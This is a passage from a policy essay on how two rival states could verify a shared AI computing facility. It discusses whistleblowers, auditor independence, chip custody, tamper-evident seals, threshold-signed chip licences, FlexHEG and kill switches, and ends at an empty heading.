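These numbers also affect how much B can infer from a lack of reports. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 10% chance that A is cheating, and assume for simplicity that honest sites produce no false reports. A year without a report would lower that probability to about 1.5% in the first case, but only to about 8% in the other two. B therefore learns very little from a lack of reports if A's staff are frightened.

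A program for such staff would have to conceal who had talked. B could insist on private interviews of equal length with everyone at the facility, so that an informant's interview looked like any other. If a technician then reported a locked hall with 5,000 undeclared chips, B could include that hall in its next round of apparently random inspections, so that A would not learn of the tip. B would also need a way to get informants and their families out of the country. Even so, A's security service might question everyone after each round of interviews, and no procedure inside the facility could prevent that.

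Baker and colleagues propose narrowly scoped, non-public whistleblowing, in which staff could report violations without exposing everything else they know. These limits would make a whistleblowing program easier for A to accept.

OpenAI's current rules would seriously undermine a program of this kind. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish information from staff discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A company can defend these rules as protection against leaks and misunderstandings, but in an authoritarian state they would give the authorities a list of everyone who had tried to talk to the assessors.

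Staff at American companies have reasons to be careful too. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Thezvi thinks the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage others from speaking to the new assessors. Congress may be willing to pass protections for AI whistleblowers, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Such a law could stop an employer from retaliating, but it would not protect an engineer in China from the Chinese government.

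Some reports will be false. An employee might invent a story out of resentment, and an intelligence agency might plant one to justify an intrusive search. B should therefore use a report to decide where to look but not treat it as proof of a violation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes a similar argument about ambiguous technical alarms, citing overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

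### Auditors who are too close

AI companies and their evaluators come from the same small professional world. The evaluator METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, METR has too few people for the task, and Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

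Rules about money answer only part of this criticism. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will supply only computing, equipment and workspace. But an evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to be lenient even if nobody pays it.

An outside evaluator also has to negotiate what it may publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Within ten days, Anthropic had given up any veto over METR's findings. The change suggests that evaluators can win better terms, at least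 under public scrutiny.

### Inspectors who might be spies

B's own inspectors are unlikely to be too friendly to A, because they would be working for a competitor. A would expect at least some of them to report to an intelligence agency. AI companies have a milder worry, that evaluators will take secrets to other laboratories. According to the same Indian Express article, the companies have discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods.

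These measures would work poorly between two rival states. A cooling-off period doesn't help when the inspector permanently works for the rival. Observers could stop inspectors from copying files, but they would also hear every interview, and a frightened technician would say nothing in front of them. A might accept unobserved interviews if the inspectors brought no devices into the room and let A's staff search them afterwards.

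Searching inspectors for drives could catch one carrying out a model's weights, but the idea behind a better training method might fit in a sentence. The sealed room's limits on output cannot stop an inspector from remembering it. A would therefore want to decide which rooms and projects inspectors may see, and B would worry that A was using secrecy to hide a violation. One compromise is to let inspectors examine staff lists, budgets and deliveries freely, but send code and weights only to the sealed room. The inspectors would then learn much about a project's purpose without learning how it works.

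### What changes between rival states

Company audits get much of their force from institutions with authority over the company. Dean and Larsen want compute disclosures to carry legal liability, for example by including them in financial reports, so that executives have a reason to check them carefully. Courts can also intervene when voluntary oversight fails. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If A is a state, B has no comparable court.

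The parties would also have to reverse some of the terms in today's company agreements. B would have to choose its own inspectors, although A might reasonably reject individuals, as OpenAI can with Transluce's staff. B has little need for the right to publish, but it would need the inspectors' report without any redactions by A. B's inspectors would also have to stay longer than a six-week pilot to notice changes.

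Inspectors could be most useful if the parties stopped computing. The blogger David (in Somerville) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that if states agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to switch off their data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check, because the technical tools are not ready. An inspector with access to every room can confirm that machines have no power far more easily than they can establish what running machines are computing. But A and B built their facility to use it, so a shutdown could only be temporary, perhaps while they investigated a suspected breach.

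## Does anyone need physical custody of the chips?

An inspector can confirm that A's machines are off only while A lets the inspector into the building. Because A has custody of the chips, it could also tamper with the monitoring equipment, or send B's staff home and keep everything. Whether B should insist on taking the chips out of A's custody depends on what B wants. To detect a violation, B needs guarded equipment and constant access, but A can keep the chips. To prevent one, B needs a way to stop the chips from working or to keep A away from them. If B wants its 40% back after the agreement collapses, whose territory the chips are on matters a great deal.

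### Detecting a violation

The case for leaving the chips with A rests on Scher and Thiergart's view that inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't mature yet. MIRI's *Summary* of their report suggests an arrangement like the START treaty, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces without handing those forces to a neutral party. Under an earlier treaty, signed in 1987, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, checking what came out, while the factory stayed under Soviet and then Russian control.

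Scher and Thiergart add that verification depends mainly on where the chips are, and much less on who owns or uses them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would apply this idea by requiring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Sites with the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s could usually stay where they are and add monitoring equipment, while clusters below 1,000 would move into shared buildings. Owners could sell their chips to the government, or keep them and use them for permitted work. Under these rules, A could keep possession of the example facility.

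The argument for a neutral custodian is that whoever holds the hardware can alter it. A has the building plans, the tools and plenty of unsupervised time, so it could, for example, replace a power sensor with one that repeats yesterday's readings. But to detect cheating, B only has to notice such tampering, not prevent it. A refusal to let inspectors in would also be informative, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal itself as a violation.

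### Guarding equipment that A keeps

Engineers distinguish tamper-proof equipment, which resists a break-in, from tamper-evident equipment, which reveals one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes tamper-evident equipment as hard to alter without leaving traces that an inspector would easily notice and an attacker could not easily hide. Tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects the equipment and is willing to act on what they find.

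A seal is the simplest example. Inspectors could close a server cabinet by threading a bundle of fine optical fibers through the door and locking the ends into a clasp, which cuts some of the fibers at random. Light shone through the bundle makes a pattern of dots, which the inspectors photograph. Anyone who opened the door would have to reproduce that pattern in a new seal to hide it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used seals of this kind on nuclear material. Inspectors also need to check the rest of the cabinet, because someone could cut a panel out of the back without disturbing the seal.

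Cameras can do some of this when no inspector is present. Avellar and Grunewald describe IAEA cameras in containers that show any attempt to open them, and remote-controlled cameras that UN inspectors installed at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. The camera could digitally sign each frame inside its sealed container to make it harder for A to substitute fake footage. A could still hold a screen in front of the lens, so each camera should be in view of another.

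Cankaya expects this kind of physical monitoring to remain necessary. Nobody outside a state knows everything its engineers can do, so Cankaya considers complete protection against tampering by them unlikely in the near future, if ever. The low-trust design therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the equipment whenever it is in use. Attackers can practise on copies of the equipment at home, but in the real building they would have to get past every layer of defense at once.

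Guards can take bribes or obey secret orders. Cankaya suggests choosing inspection teams from diverse backgrounds, so that the members watch each other. A large team isn't enough by itself. If A appoints three guards out of four, those three can all follow the same order. Each post needs at least one person from each side at all times. Two people around the clock, each working 40 hours a week, means

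2 × 168 ÷ 40 = 8.4,

or nine people for every post, before holidays and illness. A would also want escorts for B's guards, a practice that Baker and colleagues note is familiar from decades of nuclear arms control.

For a cluster that checks confidential records, Baker and colleagues propose that B supply, secure and operate the computers, so that A cannot change the results. A would control the surroundings, block radio signals and search people for storage devices as they leave, so that B cannot get A's secrets out. The parties could protect the monitoring equipment in the main halls in a similar way, with B's guards beside the equipment and A's at the exits.

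Some alterations are invisible from outside, so inspectors also need to take parts away. They would choose serial numbers at random, remove the parts before A could swap them, and have a laboratory cut them open and compare them with the approved design. As with false records, 300 random picks would probably include an altered chip if A had altered 1% of them. Destroying 300 chips would cost $9 million, compared with $3 billion for all 100,000, at the $30,000 price Baker and colleagues use for an H100.

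Random removal works for chips because A would have to alter many of them to gain much. It is less useful for a small number of important devices. If the facility has 500 network taps and A can cheat by altering just one, the inspectors would have to examine 475 to have a 95% chance of picking it. They would do better to check every tap before installation and watch it from then on.

The building itself may also hide rooms that could hold extra chips, or cables that bypass the taps. Baker and colleagues suggest copying an IAEA practice in which inspectors check a plant's design and visit during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes. Visiting a data center during construction would help because cables are much easier to find before the builders pour the concrete.

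A can keep the chips under this arrangement, but it has to let foreigners stand guard inside one of its most valuable buildings for years. It may dislike that almost as much as giving up the chips.

### Preventing a violation

Seals, cameras and guards can warn B, but they can't stop A from using force. In December 2002, North Korea broke the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear site, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The agency knew immediately but couldn't stop it. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon less than four years later.

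If A expelled B's guards and used every chip, it would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. This is A's breakout time, the time a party that breaks the agreement needs to gain an important advantage. A stricter limit would leave B with much less time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, and the example facility could reach that limit in about seven hours.

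The draft treaty discusses the objection that its breakout time is too short because it leaves the chips intact. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. But people would lose the use of existing AI systems, so the draft accepts the shorter breakout time. It relies on good verification and on other countries' willingness to act quickly.

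A neutral or joint custodian could lengthen the warning time without destroying anything. If A doesn't hold the chips, it cannot start a forbidden run just by ordering its own staff to. It has to deceive the custodian or take the site by force, and the custodian may have time to cut the power. How much time it has depends on the location. A's police could clear a building in A's capital in an afternoon, but to take a site abroad, A would have to pressure or attack another country.

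Secure chips might achieve something similar without being moved. Scher and Thiergart suggest that if chips could reliably enforce an agreement's rules, the parties might not need to know where the chips were. In one version Baker and colleagues discuss, chips slow themselves down unless they regularly receive a signed permission. If they instead stopped completely without one, A could seize the building and gain only the computation that the current permissions allowed.

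The length of those permissions would determine how much computing A could do after a seizure. The facility can perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. If each permission lasted a week, A could perform at most 2.4 × 10^25 operations, about a quarter of the limit. If the chips could run for three months without contact, the period Petrie and colleagues suggested for software updates, A could perform 3.1 × 10^26, three times the limit.

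The method fails if A can disable the lock, and A would have 100,000 chips to practise on. Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related features. If a flaw meant replacing four million H100s, the new chips would cost about $120 billion.

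Adding a separate security processor to existing chips would avoid replacing them, but Scher and Thiergart point out that somebody would need temporary physical access to each chip. So for now, chips that enforce rules would still have to sit in a guarded building. Better chips might eventually reduce the number of guards and give B more time after a seizure.

### Keeping a share if the agreement collapses

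An agreement can collapse without anyone cheating, for instance because a new government withdraws from it. AI Futures' *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow the development of superintelligence. Its authors recommend this plan, but according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, they estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Parties to such an agreement should plan for its end when they decide where to put the chips.

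B's 40% of the facility is 40,000 chips, worth $1.2 billion at the H100 price. If A agreed to hand them over, B's crews would have to disconnect, pack and ship 5,000 servers of eight chips each. At 100 servers a day, the work would take 50 days, and A could change its mind on any of those days. B would also need a building ready to receive the servers, with about 40 megawatts of power. Without one, the chips would sit idle and lose value as newer ones came out.

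Locks on the chips wouldn't help B recover its share. If B stopped sending permissions, the chips would stop working for both parties. That might be a useful threat against A, but B would still have lost its $1.2 billion.

Data are easier to recover than chips because B can store encrypted copies elsewhere, perhaps in a data embassy like Estonia's. To keep its share of the computing power, B needs either custody of enough chips itself or a custodian that would be willing and able to release them.

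### Five places to put 100,000 chips

The table compares five placements and assumes that both parties have guards at every site. The guards would make tampering harder to hide, but could not hold the building against a government that sent troops.

| Placement | Who can tamper | Who can seize the chips | Who can switch them off | What remains after a breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party at home: 60,000 chips with A, 40,000 with B | Each party, with its own chips | Each party already holds its own | Each party, at its own site | Each keeps its share. A could reach 10^26 operations in 48 days, B in 72. |
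| A hosts all the chips | A | A | A, and also B if the chips need its permission | A has everything and could reach the limit in 29 days. B has a legal claim and its data backups. |
| Third country | The operator and the host government | The host, or a stronger state that pressures or invades it | The operator, the host, or anyone able to damage the site | Whatever the host agrees to release |
| Independent custodian | The custodian's staff | The government of the territory where the site is | The custodian and that government | Chips that the custodian returns or keeps switched off, if the local government allows it |
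| Split between sites: 50,000 jointly owned chips in each country | Each host, at its own site | Each host, up to half the chips | Each host, at its own site | Each holds half and could reach the limit in 58 days. |

Keeping each party's chips at home best protects both parties' shares. It does little to prevent a violation, because either party can expel the other's guards and keep using its chips. It also gives up much of the benefit of a shared facility, since the parties can't take turns using all 100,000 chips for a month at a time.

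Splitting jointly owned chips between two sites preserves some of this benefit. Each party could use both sites, though a single training run across them would depend on long-distance connections. If one host seized its half, the other could do the same, so neither would gain much by seizing first. But A paid for 60% of the chips and might not accept ending up with half. If A hosted 60,000 of the chips instead, the result after a breakdown would be the same as if each party had kept its own chips at home.

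Placing the chips in a third country takes them out of both parties' territory but gives the host government power over them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that a host can use a large data center as leverage in a diplomatic dispute because moving it would be expensive. The host also cannot guarantee the site's safety. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. The strikes interrupted the power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. An attacker can also shut down a large cluster without reaching the chips, by disabling the cooling, transformers or generators.

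In *AI 2040*, AI Futures treats this vulnerability as an advantage and proposes a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. As Friedman describes it, the plan would put Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. If A broke the agreement, B could destroy A's chips without attacking A's territory, and vice versa. Each party could therefore stop the other without relying on a neutral custodian or secure chips.

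Friedman objects that exposed chips could make a crisis more dangerous. Nuclear deterrence relies partly on weapons that can survive a first strike and be used to retaliate. If a data center cannot survive an attack, its owner may be tempted to use it before losing it, and the other side may be tempted to strike or seize it during a false alarm. Canada and Mongolia also have their own interests and might refuse. This arrangement is probably the worst of them for keeping one's share after a collapse, because each party has deliberately put its chips within the other's reach.

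An independent custodian would be a better choice for parties that want to prevent violations without threatening to destroy anything. But the custodian has to build on some country's land, which exposes it to that country's risks, and A and B might recruit its employees as spies. Friedman argues that even an elaborate verification system leaves the parties trusting the inspectors, the monitoring hardware, the rules of evidence and whoever settles disputes. With a custodian, they would also have to trust its management and security staff.

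For two states that expect to remain rivals, the safest starting point seems to be for each to keep its chips at home under the other's guard, because neither would lose its share if the arrangement collapsed. A single site better suits partners that could bear to lose what they put in.

### Legal jurisdiction and actual control

The table lists who could do something, which may differ from who has the legal right to do it. If a company from B operates the facility on A's territory, A can claim jurisdiction over the site and B over the company. Richardson and colleagues point out that the governments of users whose data are stored there may also make claims.

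Suppose the two governments quarrel. B orders the company to stop all of A's jobs, and headquarters cancels the local staff's accounts. A orders the same staff to keep the machines running and posts police at the door. If the staff can run the site without headquarters, A has control regardless of B's law. If the software needs daily approval from headquarters, B has control, at least until A's engineers bypass that requirement. The company might also stall both governments, since it has employees in one country and most of its assets in the other.

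So besides the contract, B needs to check who can enter the building, who holds the administrator passwords, who supplies electricity and spare parts, and how long the site could run without outside help. A treaty can forbid the host's police to enter, as Luxembourg's treaty with Estonia does for Estonia's data embassy, but it protects the site only as long as the host respects it.

Many governments already depend on foreign operators. In Richardson and colleagues' data, US companies accounted for all operator-linked investment value in 26 countries, and Chinese companies did so in eight. The researchers suggest that operators could keep records of computer use, verify AI companies' commitments and enforce rules on a government's behalf. This would give the United States influence over chips it has already allowed abroad.

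### Precedents from nuclear energy and supercomputing

The most ambitious precedent for neutral custody is the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which American officials and scientists wrote in 1946. The report argued that inspection alone would fail if states ran their own plants for making nuclear explosives, because the plants could also serve peaceful purposes and inspectors would have to judge each state's intentions. It proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. A state that built its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

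The United States presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no state could veto. The Soviet Union refused and wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first, whereas the American plan let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were in place. Either order would have put one side at a disadvantage for a time, and A and B could face the same problem if one of them had to give up its chips first.

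The 1946 plan separated dangerous nuclear activities from safe ones, but that division doesn't fit AI chips well. Few plants could make nuclear explosives then, and the authority could have left other nuclear work to hospitals and universities. The same AI chips can be used to train a dangerous model or to analyze X-rays. An authority that owned every chip capable of a forbidden training run would own most of the world's AI industry, which private companies have already built. This is one reason more recent proposals focus on monitoring chips and let their owners keep them.

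A much smaller version of international ownership does exist. The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, which received its first fuel in 2019. The reserve can hold up to 90 tonnes, enough to run a large power reactor for about three years. A country can buy fuel from it if political events cut off its normal supply and it has complied with its nuclear obligations. The IAEA decides who gets the uranium, while Kazakhstan provides the site and is responsible for its security.

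The fuel bank shows that an international body can own a sensitive stockpile on a state's territory. But someone who seized the fuel bank would gain far less than someone who seized a data center. Low-enriched uranium cannot make a bomb without further enrichment, and Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant of its own. Anyone who seized the example facility with its power supply intact could start training almost at once. Members also use the fuel bank only in an emergency, whereas A and B would need their chips every day, so the custodian would have to run a computing service and decide whose jobs came first, as well as guard the chips.

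The IAEA's ordinary inspections are closer to the option of guarded premises. States keep their reactors and nuclear material, and inspectors use records, measurements, seals and cameras to check that no material has gone missing. The agency's threshold for plutonium is eight kilograms, roughly what a first bomb might require. It aims to detect a diversion within about a month if the material could go into a weapon with little further processing. This fits the conclusion that a state can keep custody and still provide useful evidence, though Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

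But A can misuse a chip without moving it, whereas plutonium has to leave its declared place before anyone can put it in a bomb. A facility could train a forbidden model with every seal intact and every chip present. The parties would therefore have to combine the IAEA's methods with some record of the computing. The nuclear system is also unequal, because the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at sites they offer voluntarily. As a result, the IAEA has little experience of inspecting the most powerful states against their will. If A and B are the United States and China, each would have to accept more inspection than it does now at its nuclear plants.

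The example facility most closely resembles a European supercomputer such as LUMI, in Kajaani, Finland. LUMI belongs to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body that buys supercomputers with money from the EU and participating countries. CSC, a Finnish company owned by the state and universities, runs it. EuroHPC distributes half of the computing time among researchers across Europe, and the countries in the LUMI consortium divide the other half according to how much they paid.

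LUMI shows that many countries can buy one machine, leave it with a single host and divide its time by a formula. It is much weaker evidence on whether B should trust A, because the other countries don't expect Finland to seize the computer or read their researchers' files for military purposes. They could also take a serious dispute to the EU's courts, whose rulings Finland normally obeys, whereas A and B have no court that both would obey.

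## How can control be divided so that no party can act alone?

Without a court that both would obey, A and B could set up the chips to run only with permission that neither can give alone. A would still possess the chips, but B would hold part of the key.

Who has a veto depends on how many signatures the chips require. If they run only when both A and B sign, either party can stop them by refusing. If one signature is enough, neither can stop them alone, because the other can still sign. In general, if k out of n parties must sign, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to stop the chips.

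### Splitting a key

Anyone who holds the whole secret key for a digital signature can sign alone. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a key into shares that are useless until someone combines enough of them. The simplest version works because two points determine a straight line but one point does not.

Suppose the secret is 11, and any two of A, B and a neutral party, C, should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Someone picks a random slope, here 5, and uses the line

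y = 11 + 5x.

The secret is the line's height at x = 0. Each party receives the remainder when the height at its own point is divided by 17. At x = 1 the height is 16, so A receives 16. At x = 2 it is 21, so B receives 4. At x = 3 it is 26, so C receives 9.

If A and B combine their shares, they can calculate the line's slope, 4 − 16 = −12, which is the same as 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from A's share then gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11. A alone learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely. For example, a secret of 0 would require a slope of 16, and a secret of 1 would require a slope of 15. Real keys are nearly 80 digits long, so nobody can guess them. To require three shares, the parties can use a parabola instead of a line.

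### Signing without assembling the key

The person who splits a signing key into shares has the whole key, and so does any computer that later combines the shares. Either could keep a copy and sign alone from then on. Threshold signatures avoid this because the whole key never exists in one place.

The parties first create the key jointly. Each chooses a line and tells each of the others only that party's point on it. If A chooses 4 + 2x, B chooses 6 + 2x and C chooses 1 + x, the three lines add up to 11 + 5x. The key is 11, but no party sees it. A adds the three heights at x = 1, which are 6, 8 and 2, to get its share of 16. B and C do the same at x = 2 and x = 3 to get theirs.

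To sign, A and B each do part of the calculation. On this line, the secret equals twice A's share minus B's. Suppose a signature were the secret multiplied by the message, and the message were 3. A would send 2 × 16 × 3 = 96, which leaves 11, and B would send −4 × 3 = −12, which is the same as 5. The sum is 16, the same result as using the whole secret, since 11 × 3 = 33, which leaves 16. This version is insecure because anyone could divide the signature by 3 to find the secret. Real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody can feasibly reverse.

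The parties could also keep separate keys and have the chip check several signatures. But with threshold signatures, the chip needs only one public key, even if the membership changes, because the parties can issue new shares of the same secret. They must also delete the old shares, or two former members could still sign.

### Chips that need a licence

The parties could use such a key to sign short-lived licences for the chips. In Petrie's design (*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, 2024), a licence is a small file that names one chip and allows it a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work. Each licence also has a number, which must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before, so the owner cannot use the same one twice. The chip checks these details and the signature, then counts down the cycles and halts at zero until it receives another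 licence. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little under six days at two billion cycles a second.

B can stop the chips by no longer signing licences. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) points out that a command to switch off would be unreliable, because it might not reach chips that someone had shielded and disconnected from the internet. Petrie's later design uses the thousands of security blocks described earlier. Each block produces a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number. The main version of the block stores no secret key for an attacker to extract. Its allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so chips that A unplugged and moved to another building would need new licences to start.

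A might save up licences before breaking the agreement. At the example facility, five week-long licences per chip would be enough for 10^26 operations. Petrie (2024) suggests issuing new licences only after the chip has proved it used the old ones.

These licences do not fit the example agreement well. B is supposed to have a veto over training runs above 10^26 operations, but not over A's other work. A chip uses up clock cycles just as fast when it answers a doctor's question as when it trains a model, so B could block a forbidden run only by stopping A's other work too. Petrie leaves licences for particular models or workloads, and approval by several parties, to future work.

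### Encrypted weights and data

The parties can also split the key that decrypts a file. Suppose A and B train a model together and store its weights only in encrypted form. To run it, each party checks the chips' attestation and sends its share of the key to a trusted execution environment. The shares are combined only there, and the software erases the key when the job ends. Even if A held every drive in the building, it could not read the weights without B's share. The same method would let B block a use of the pooled dataset, though it would not protect a copy that A had already decrypted.

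Losing a share of a key can be as serious as leaking one. In 2025, an association of professional cryptographers had to annul an online election because one of three trustees lost his share of the decryption key, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The count required all three shares so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes. Letting any two trustees decrypt the result would have saved the election, but it would also have allowed two trustees to collude.

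### Changing the rules

A jointly controlled licence achieves little if one party can rewrite the software that checks it. In Petrie's 2024 design, anyone with the chipmaker's signing key could issue firmware that skips the check, even if A and B had split the licence key. The chipmaker could also release such firmware by mistake. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards, then accidentally lifted the restriction for some users by releasing a test version of its software.

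FlexHEG would put the rules under joint control. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, a guarantee processor accepts new rules only if every member of a small group of approvers signs them. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs, and smaller states could share a seat. Each set of rules expires, as in the earlier FlexHEG design. Otherwise, owners could ignore new restrictions by never installing them.

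Unanimity protects each approver from rules designed to hurt it. But a new restriction can pass only if the approver least worried about the danger agrees. If the approvers fail to agree before the old rules expire, every chip locks. An approver that had secretly learned to bypass the lock could refuse to sign and be left with the only working chips.

Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules unchanged. This doesn't help if A and B are the only approvers, because a majority of two requires both. They could let either party extend the rules alone, but then A could agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for a hidden data center. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. B could require every chip to attest to its current version, but A might claim that the missing chips had been lost in transit. Another possible remedy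 is to keep each approver's key inside a device that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign two conflicting versions, but nobody has worked out the details.

The original FlexHEG idea included rules that limit future rules, so that nobody could later use the chips for surveillance, for example. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls these limits a critical element of the idea, but concludes that key aspects of it are probably infeasible in early versions. A limit such as "no rule may disadvantage a particular state" is hard to express precisely enough for a computer to check. A ratchet, which only lets the rules become looser, would be easier to build. It might suit parties that start with a very strict limit, but they could not tighten the rules if a new danger were discovered.

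### How many parties should have to agree?

The table compares three voting rules. It assumes that each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share in a given year, that a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each share, and that all these events are independent.

| Rule | Who can cause deadlock | Who can overrule whom | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft | If one party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
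| Two of two | Either party | Nobody | 9.8% | 0.25% | Everything stops |
| Two of three | Any two | Any two can overrule the third | 0.7% | 0.7% | The other two can continue, but each now has a veto |
| Five of seven | Any three | Any five can overrule the other two | 0.4% | 0.0006% | The other six can continue if five agree |

Backup copies would make losses less likely, but would give thieves more places to look.

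Two-of-two is the only one of these rules that gives both A and B a veto. It is also the most fragile, since one lost share or one government's refusal stops all 100,000 chips. Under two-of-three, B can no longer block A without C's help. C would have the deciding vote in every dispute, so both sides would have a strong reason to bribe or threaten it.

A larger board makes one bribe less useful, but it can't break a deadlock between two parties that both have vetoes. With seven votes and a threshold of five, a state needs three votes to block a decision alone. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on that much power, because the others could otherwise pass a rule that slows down the chips or models they depend on. Suppose A and B get three votes each and C gets the seventh. A and B together have six votes and can pass anything, while either of them plus C has only four. C's vote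 never affects the outcome, so the board is effectively two-of-two.

The parties can reduce the damage by using different rules for different decisions. For example, a training run above 10^26 operations might need approval from both A and B, while any two of A, B and C could renew the licences for ordinary work. B would keep the veto it bargained for, but could not shut down A's other work without C's help. This would require chips that can recognise a large training run.

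### Letting either side halt the chips

AI 2040's *Plan A*, a proposed US-China agreement to delay superintelligence, would apply a two-of-two rule to both countries' AI industries. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chips in the monitored data centers would eventually have cryptographic software that lets either government halt their work at any time, so they could run only while both were willing. This is meant to prevent either side from breaking the agreement.

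If the software isn't ready in time, the data centers would use cruder kill switches or be easy to stop in some other way, such as by cutting off the electricity. That might not work quickly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost grid power. So B's guards would need access to the generators and batteries as well as the main switch.

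Aarne and Petrie mention nearly the opposite arrangement, in which chips could run with a licence from any one of several major states. Chips would stop only if all of those states refused. This would protect each of these states from being shut down by its rivals, but it would not stop a state from cheating, because it could sign its own licences.

A single government can also hold the power to halt AI systems. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announces a US bill that would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill would apply to models that cost at least $100 million to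 train. It might make American systems easier to stop, but it would not give China a say in when to stop them.

### Extortion and dependence

A party with a halt power can use it to make demands unrelated to safety. B might refuse to renew the licences unless A gave it half the machine time. B would lose money too while the chips sat idle, since it paid for 40% of them. If $3 billion of chips last five years, each idle day wastes about $1.6 million. But a shutdown would hurt A much more than B if A's hospitals relied on the facility and B's did not.

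A delay would give A time to negotiate or move essential work elsewhere. Petrie (2025) recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not immediately stop the chips and the parties have time to send new licences by satellite or carry them in on a drive. The delay would have to be well under a month, or A could complete the forbidden run before the chips stopped.

The chips could also slow down instead of stopping when a licence expires, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests. At 10% of its normal speed, the facility would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. A could still use the remaining capacity for its hospitals.

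A third option is to exempt essential services. Aarne and Petrie suggest applying the veto to chips used for AI research and giving chips that serve users a permanent right to run certain work, such as models the parties have already approved. But exempting 5,000 general-purpose chips would leave A enough for the 19-month secret run, so the exempt chips would have to be unable to train large models. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that such permanent rules would be very hard to build into early versions of FlexHEG.

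### Theft and sabotage

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company compares them to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with it. Nvidia adds that its processors are in MRI machines and air-traffic radar systems.

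Part of this objection does not apply to the licensing proposals. They concern specialised AI chips, and A and B would know about the mechanism and could examine it. Splitting the key prevents a thief who steals one share from issuing licences. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If the facility had ten batches, a stolen key would unlock 10,000 chips instead of 100,000.

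Sabotage is harder to prevent than unauthorised use. An attacker who wants to run chips without permission has to steal enough shares to sign, but under a two-of-two rule, an attacker who wants to stop the chips only has to destroy every copy of one share. Backups in several countries and licences that outlast a short attack would help. Petrie also acknowledges that a flaw in the security blocks could stop legitimate work.

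### Bypassing the check

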